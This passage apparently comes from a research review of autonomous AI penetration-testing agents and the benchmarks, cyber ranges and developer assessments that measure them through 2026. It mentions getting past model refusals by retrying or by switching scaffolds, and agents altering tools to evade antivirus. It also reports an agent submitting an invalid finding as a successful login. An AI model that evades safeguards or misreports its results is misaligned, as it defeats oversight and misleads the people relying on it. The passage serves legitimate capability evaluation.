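With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in its extended reasoning mode, version 2 solved 91% of the XBOW tasks, rooted 12 of the 13 machines and took over 4 of the 5 GOAD hosts. The best results from the four older scaffolds, on any model, were 61% of the tasks, 9 machines and 2 hosts. The 91% came from the best of three trials, which averaged 89%. The PentestGPT project page reports a similar result for an XBOW experiment in December 2025, with 90 of 104 tasks solved (86.5%).

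The group then built the system up in stages, starting with plain shell access, in which the model only types commands and reads the output. The table shows each stage, with the original PentestGPT for comparison. All rows use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode.

| | XBOW | Machines (13) | GOAD hosts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| Plain shell access | 54% | 8 | 2 |
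| Plus tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus difficulty planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus memory (full version 2) | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The original scaffold worked no better than using no special scaffold. In 2023 the same design had helped GPT-4 complete at least 43 more sub-tasks, so its advantage had disappeared within about three years.

Version 2's scaffold did clearly help. The tool layer gave the largest gain on XBOW and none on GOAD, which fits the idea that short tasks fail for lack of tools and long ones for lack of planning. The gains from the later steps are less certain, because results on the 13 machines varied by about one machine between trials, as much as some of the gains, and GOAD is only one network. The group also added the parts in a fixed order, so the results don't show how the planner would do without the new tools.

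Better models and better scaffolding appear to have contributed roughly equally to PentestGPT's improvement on XBOW. Moving the original version from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raised its score by 26 points, from 27% to 53%. Replacing it with version 2, also on GPT-5.2, added another 32 points.

### Falafel and PlayerTwo

The planner changed how PentestGPT handled Falafel, one of the hard machines that no chatbot solved in 2023. The original version extracted scrambled passwords from the site's database and kept trying to crack them. After 47 failures, it had lost too much context to reconsider. Version 2 also started by cracking, but the failures raised the difficulty score and the agent looked for other ways past the login. In its reference library, it found a documented quirk in how the site's programming language compares values, and used it to log in without the password. The memory store then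 carried each new set of credentials to the next stage.

The same pattern held across the benchmark, where the original system followed a path for an average of 12.4 steps before changing course and version 2 followed one for 5.1.

PlayerTwo was the only machine that version 2 couldn't root. Getting in required attacking a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the service and probed it three times without success, and the software then dropped the branch. This followed its rules, because repeated failure and an unknown distance to the goal both raise the index. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't distinguish a hopeless path from an unfamiliar one that needs a new idea. Version 2 is better at searching among known kinds of attack than at inventing new ones.

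### Whether planning adds what better models cannot

Deng and colleagues conclude that difficulty-aware planning provides a benefit that better models can't replace. The comparison of 91% against 61% is weak support for this because the older scaffolds kept their own tools. The ablation is fairer because it tests the planner and memory with the new tools already in place. Together, they raised the XBOW score by 17 points and added three machines and two GOAD hosts.

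Some evidence also suggests that extra reasoning doesn't close the gap. The group ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with and without their reasoning modes. Reasoning raised nearly all the scores, but version 2's average lead over the best older scaffold on XBOW stayed at about 27 points.

That is still a test within one generation of models. The original PentestGPT also looked like a lasting improvement when its designers had only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to test it on. Parts of version 2 may become outdated in the same way. Its rule for compressing context at 40% comes from experiments with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older than the models in the main evaluation. The planner may stay useful longer than that rule, but only tests on later models can show whether it does.

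Public walkthroughs are another problem, at least for the 13 old machines. Deng and colleagues accept that the walkthroughs may have inflated the scores, but argue that planning doesn't depend on knowing a particular flaw. As in 2023, contamination casts more doubt on the absolute score, 12 out of 13, than on the lead over other scaffolds. The failure on PlayerTwo, also a retired machine, suggests that a published solution was not always enough.

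### The live season

The group tested version 2 on new machines by entering it in Season 8 of Hack The Box's competition, which ran from May to August 2025. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, the agent completed 10 of the 13 machines, including all four easy ones, all four medium ones and two of the three hard ones. It completed neither of the two machines rated "insane", the top category. The group reports that it ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. The result is evidence of what the whole system could do, but it doesn't show how much the planner contributed, because the group entered none of its other systems for comparison.

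The dates are hard to reconcile with the ranking. Hack The Box's *Sharpen your offensive skills with Season 8* (2025) says that the first machine came out on 17 May and that the season was to last 13 weeks. At one new machine a week, the last would have appeared around 9 August. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) announced the model on 5 August. Under the rule in Hack The Box's *Community update #1* (2023), a machine counts towards the season for one week and stays playable afterwards. If that rule still applied, Opus 4.1 could have earned points on only the last two machines. Perhaps an earlier model made the first attempts, or perhaps the group ran Opus 4.1 on machines whose scoring week was over and worked out the rank in some other way.

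The ten completions may be valid even if the rank is wrong. Version 2 solved two hard machines, including Certificate, and 0xW1LD's walkthrough of Certificate is dated 4 October 2025. More than a month earlier, on 28 August, Hack The Box was already looking back on Season 8 in *Summon your strength for Season 9* (2025). If the group finished its runs during the season, the agent probably had no published solution to Certificate to copy.

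## What the evidence says about frontier models in 2026

By mid-2026, PentestGPT could run without a human operator. Deng and colleagues' release at that time directed Claude Code or Codex, the general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. By default, the agent surveyed the target, attacked it and produced a walkthrough. The 2023 design was still available as a legacy mode, in which a person carried out the steps. Building on coding agents was reasonable because they had done well against specialised scaffolds in Peng and colleagues' comparison.

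### Old and new versions on the same machines

Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested both versions on three practice machines. They ran the legacy version on university computers with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). A person executed the model's commands and returned the full output, but did not choose actions or correct mistakes.

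The autonomous version used Claude Opus 4.8 in two roles, a Supervisor that picks the next task and an Executor that carries it out. Ordinary software runs this loop and accepts a finding only if its text exactly matches real tool output.

| | Legacy version, Kimi K2.5 | Autonomous version, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved in 5 of 5 trials | Solved in 3 of 3 trials |
| Bob | 0 of 1 (7 of 14 sub-tasks) | 3 of 3 |
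| Tr0ll | 0 of 2 (9 and 7 of 14 sub-tasks) | 3 of 3 |

The autonomous version was also much faster. It solved the Bob machine in about 27 minutes on average, at a cost of $5.99. The legacy version spent 156 minutes on model reasoning alone before stalling on it.

The model, scaffold, memory system, and degree of autonomy all changed at once, so Lovelace and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the model or the scaffold. All three machines have public walkthroughs, so contamination may have helped either model. The perfect score also leaves out runs that ended in a crash, a refusal, or a budget limit reached while the agent was still making progress. Excluding these runs is a fair way to study reasoning, but a user would count some of them as failures.

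Some of the early Claude trials ended because Anthropic restricts high-risk cybersecurity work. The interruptions were no longer a problem once the group got approved access through the company's Cyber Verification Program. Kimi K2.5, the weaker model, required no such approval, so it was easier to obtain.

Kimi's results in a 2023 scaffold are weak evidence about the limits of open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks, and a closed model from almost seven months earlier on longer attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this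 by retrying a few times.

### Memory or planning

Lost context was the most common cause of failure in 2023, so Lovelace and colleagues tried giving both versions notes on the parts of the target that the agent had already examined. The planner could use these notes before choosing its next task.

The notes did not improve outcomes. The autonomous version solved every admitted trial with or without them. On Tr0ll, the average number of Supervisor decisions fell from 9.0 to 6.3 with the notes, but with three runs per condition the drop could easily be chance. The group tried the notes in the legacy version only on Metasploitable 2, where the notes nearly tripled the reasoning time per cycle.

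This was a weak test of memory, though. The autonomous agent never repeated an earlier survey task in either condition, so there was no forgetting for the notes to prevent.

The three failed legacy runs are more informative. In each, the agent had evidence that pointed to a way forward but did not use it. In one Tr0ll run, it found a file whose name was the password, mistook the decoy text inside for the password, and spent about ten cycles guessing logins. A memory problem played some part in the other Tr0ll run, where the agent went back over a recording of network traffic as though it had never analysed it, but that run ended because the agent misread a clue.

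To test the autonomous version on a longer attack, the group ran it three times on Enigma, an active Hack The Box machine. These runs used Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8 according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). All three used up their 60 decisions without gaining a foothold. The agent created 56 to 59 tasks per run, nearly all of them for mapping services or testing ideas. The final records of two runs contain no attempt at exploitation, though a crash had erased one exploitation task. The agent never repeated a task with the same objective, which suggests it had not forgotten its earlier work, but it kept splitting its investigation of the same two exposed services into smaller questions.

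Lovelace and colleagues take this as a sign that planning limits these agents more than memory does. The records fit that reading, but two other explanations are possible. PentestGPT's maintainers saw the same pattern in their own Enigma run, so the scaffold may contribute to it. Enigma was also the only one of the four targets still active, so the agent may have stalled because it had no published walkthrough to recall.

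### Cyber ranges

Government assessors now rely on longer tests than those that target a single machine. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 hosts. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* from April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished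 Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Counting completed steps gives credit for partial progress, much as PentestGPT's sub-tasks did. AISI's posts on these ranges do not cite PentestGPT, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. Academic papers show clearer links. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists PentestGPT's 13 machines among the benchmarks it is meant to improve on.

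Liu and colleagues built eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, of which only 43 lie on an attack route. The best of six agents, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 15.0%, excluding 12 trials that it refused to continue.

These scores are lower than AISI's, but the tests differ in several ways. Each agent had 500 steps and two hours. Most of the hosts offered no way to advance, and the agents wasted many steps on them. The agents also failed to follow up on their successes. After taking over a company wiki in one range, they did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have given them access to the next system. Deng and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2026, which they classified as a failure to link completed stages.

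### The developers' own assessments

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

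Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, are consistent with a high rating. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every attempt at short network-attack simulations and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion scores hardly changed, rising from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

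In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published the same week, Anthropic describes their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, so the failed Enigma runs do not show what Anthropic's best model could have done in September.

The public can't always use the most capable version of a model. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first, and then to extend access for defensive work. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a score describes the model with or without such limits.

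### Agents against professionals

Practice machines and ranges are always built with a way in. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) instead used a university's live computer science network, with about 8,000 hosts. It compared ten professionals, who each spent up to ten hours on the network, with six existing agent set-ups and ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS is the researchers' own scaffold, which runs several sub-agents at once and checks their findings before submitting them.

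Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical difficulty. The best professional scored 111.4.

| Scaffold | Model | Score | Professionals outscored (of 10) | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several models | 95.2 | 9 | 9 of 11 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 | 5 | 6 of 11 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 | 2 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 | 0 | 4 of 5 |

The last three rows show that a weak scaffold can make a model look much less capable than it is. GPT-5 finished behind every professional when run in CyAgent, but ahead of half of them when run in ARTEMIS. The scaffold mattered little on Cybench, a benchmark of short capture-the-flag hacking challenges. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

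Refusals can also hide what a model is capable of. Claude Code and another scaffold, MAPTA, refused the assignment and found nothing, but ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and had no refusals.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. That is the price of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh among the 15 entrants that found anything. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

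The ranking also depends on choices that favour some entrants. The scoring rewarded difficult exploits, whereas ordinary penetration testing prioritises flaws that are easy to exploit. The comparison covered only ten hours, but a penetration test usually takes one or two weeks. One professional had done much of the external reconnaissance before the timed session. The models date from 2025, so the study is better evidence about scaffolds than about what agents can do now.

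Computing budgets also affect results, as scaffolds do. AISI tracks progress by estimating the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later beat that trend. AISI acknowledges that these tests understate the models' abilities because they use a simple scaffold and allow only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the token limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a length. On the ranges, AISI expects that increasing the budget beyond 100 million tokens would still improve results.

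A failed attempt gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the bound is loose if the testers put little work into the scaffold or set a small budget.

### Autonomous capability and human uplift

All of these tests measure what a model or agent achieves. They do not measure human uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. To measure uplift, researchers need two comparable groups of people who attack the same targets, one with the model and one without.

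PentestGPT had no unaided group for comparison, and its expert testers only carried out the model's instructions. The scores therefore measure the quality of the instructions, and could understate or overstate uplift. An expert who was free to ignore bad advice might have done far better than the score suggests, but might also have gained almost nothing from help with the port scans and other routine steps that made up much of the models' success.

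The operator in the trials by Lovelace and colleagues had the same limited role. Lin and colleagues did test people, but as competitors to the agents. Their results can help an employer judge whether an agent could replace a tester, but provide little evidence of how much a tester would gain from using one.

Tests with hints come closer to measuring how well agents work with a person. In *RangeFactory* (2026), Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of simulated network attacks with the least information about the task and 55.7% with the most. Hints raised GPT-5.5's score on Liu and colleagues' ranges from 31.7% to 46.3%. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed on the university network, and it found each of them at least once. These gains suggest that an agent could do much better with a knowledgeable partner than it does alone. But the people who wrote the hints already knew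 the answers, and a real attacker would not.

For unskilled users, autonomy makes the distinction less important. If an agent can complete an attack from a single prompt, someone who could not perform any of the steps can still get the result. Such a user needs only access to the model and to the target.

### Defenders, misleading evidence and false findings

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Lin and colleagues tested against real defences, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

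Liu and colleagues added antivirus software, decoy services or a simulated defender to some of their ranges. When antivirus software deleted an agent's tool, the agent could often alter the tool and regain access. But the agents repeatedly triggered the decoys and left warnings in the logs, which could have exposed them in a real attack.

Defenders can also feed an agent false information. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents confirm a real flaw when some of the target's responses are false. A relay sat between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable web shop. The shop handled every request normally, but in half the runs the relay changed certain responses before the agent saw them. Five models each made 15 pairs of runs on each of three flaws, 225 pairs in total. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained real evidence of the flaw and based its report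 on that evidence.

| Flaw | Success with true responses | Success with altered responses | What the relay altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database injection | 44% | 0% | Every matching response |
| Access to another customer's basket | 45% | 40% | The first two matching responses |
| Password data in a login token | 84% | 59% | The first matching response |

The agents kept working on the database flaw, typically taking 14 more actions than in the matched run, many of them repeats. In 19 of the 75 altered runs they tried a different approach, but none recovered the proof, even though a valid route to it remained open. Doubling the time limit in a smaller follow-up did not help.

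The contrast between the three flaws is partly due to the design, because the relay kept up the deception only for the database flaw. With the other two, an agent that looked again saw the truth. Still, the drop to zero in all five models is hard to dismiss. The flaw was there the whole time, so a report that left it out would give false reassurance to anyone using an agent as a tester.

PentestGPT's benchmark contained only vulnerable machines and did not measure how often models report flaws that do not exist. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on a balanced set of 150 vulnerable and harmless code samples. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless samples. The group develops competing security models and reports the lowest rate, 9.7%, for one of its own, so the comparison needs outside confirmation.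 The models also had to judge the code by reading it, whereas an agent can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

Checking reduces false findings but does not eliminate them. ARTEMIS has a module for reproducing findings before it submits them, but two of the 11 findings from its best version were invalid, as were five of the 11 from its GPT-5 version. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a code that normally means success. The server had rejected the password and sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed at once.
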